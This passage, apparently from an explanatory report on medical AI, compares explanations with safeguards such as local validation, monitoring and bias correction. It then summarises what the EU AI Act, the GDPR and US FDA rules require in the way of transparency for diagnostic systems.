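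Monitoring can detect changes that happen after validation, such as a new scanner or a new rule about markers. A sudden rise in positive results is easy to spot without knowing the correct diagnoses. A slow fall in accuracy is harder to detect, because the hospital has to follow patients until a biopsy or later illness shows whether the model was correct. Healthy patients rarely have a biopsy, and another hospital may discover a missed diagnosis years later.

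Developers can also correct bias in the model, so that doctors do not have to detect it one patient at a time. In the *Nature Medicine* study that HospiMedica describes, a model trained with a fairness constraint significantly improved accuracy and reduced differences in diagnosis between skin tones.

None of the trials described here directly compared explanations with these safeguards, so the fourth premise remains unproven. A hospital can combine several of the safeguards. If it has to choose where to start, validating the model on its own patients and monitoring it have an important advantage, because both can stop a bad model without relying on a busy clinician to interpret a picture correctly. Explanations are more useful to the engineers who then have to find out why the model failed, since they have time to edit scans and check whether the explanation is right.

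### What the law requires

Explanations are still uncommon in some areas of research. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found that only 18.8% of studies included them, mostly using Grad-CAM. It also states that regulators now expect models to be interpretable. The main rules in Europe and the United States call for something less specific than an explanation of every diagnosis.

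Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for users such as hospitals to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover, among other things, accuracy, known risks and, where the system can supply it, information that helps explain the output. The article does not prescribe heatmaps or any other method. High-risk systems include AI in medical devices that need an assessment by an outside body. The Act as adopted in 2024 set August 2027 as the starting date for these devices, so Article 13 does not yet bind their makers as of December 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the start to as late as August 2028.

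Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the main elements of certain decisions that significantly affect them, and of the role an AI system played in those decisions. It applies to a separate list of uses, which includes emergency triage of patients but not diagnostic devices in general. The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation. A hospital might meet this duty by explaining how staff used a score and what else they considered, without describing how the network works internally.

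Chanda and colleagues (2024) and He and colleagues write that the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires algorithmic decisions to be interpretable. The law's text is narrower than that. Its right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" concerns decisions made solely by automated means, so it may not apply when doctors make their own decision after considering AI advice.

In the United States, Malcom and Smith report that Food and Drug Administration guidance calls for developers to make a model's logic transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review the reasoning. Such guidance is generally not binding. Under federal law, however, some software that advises health professionals is exempt from being classed as a medical device if, among other conditions, those professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical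 images cannot use this exemption, even if clinicians can review its reasoning.
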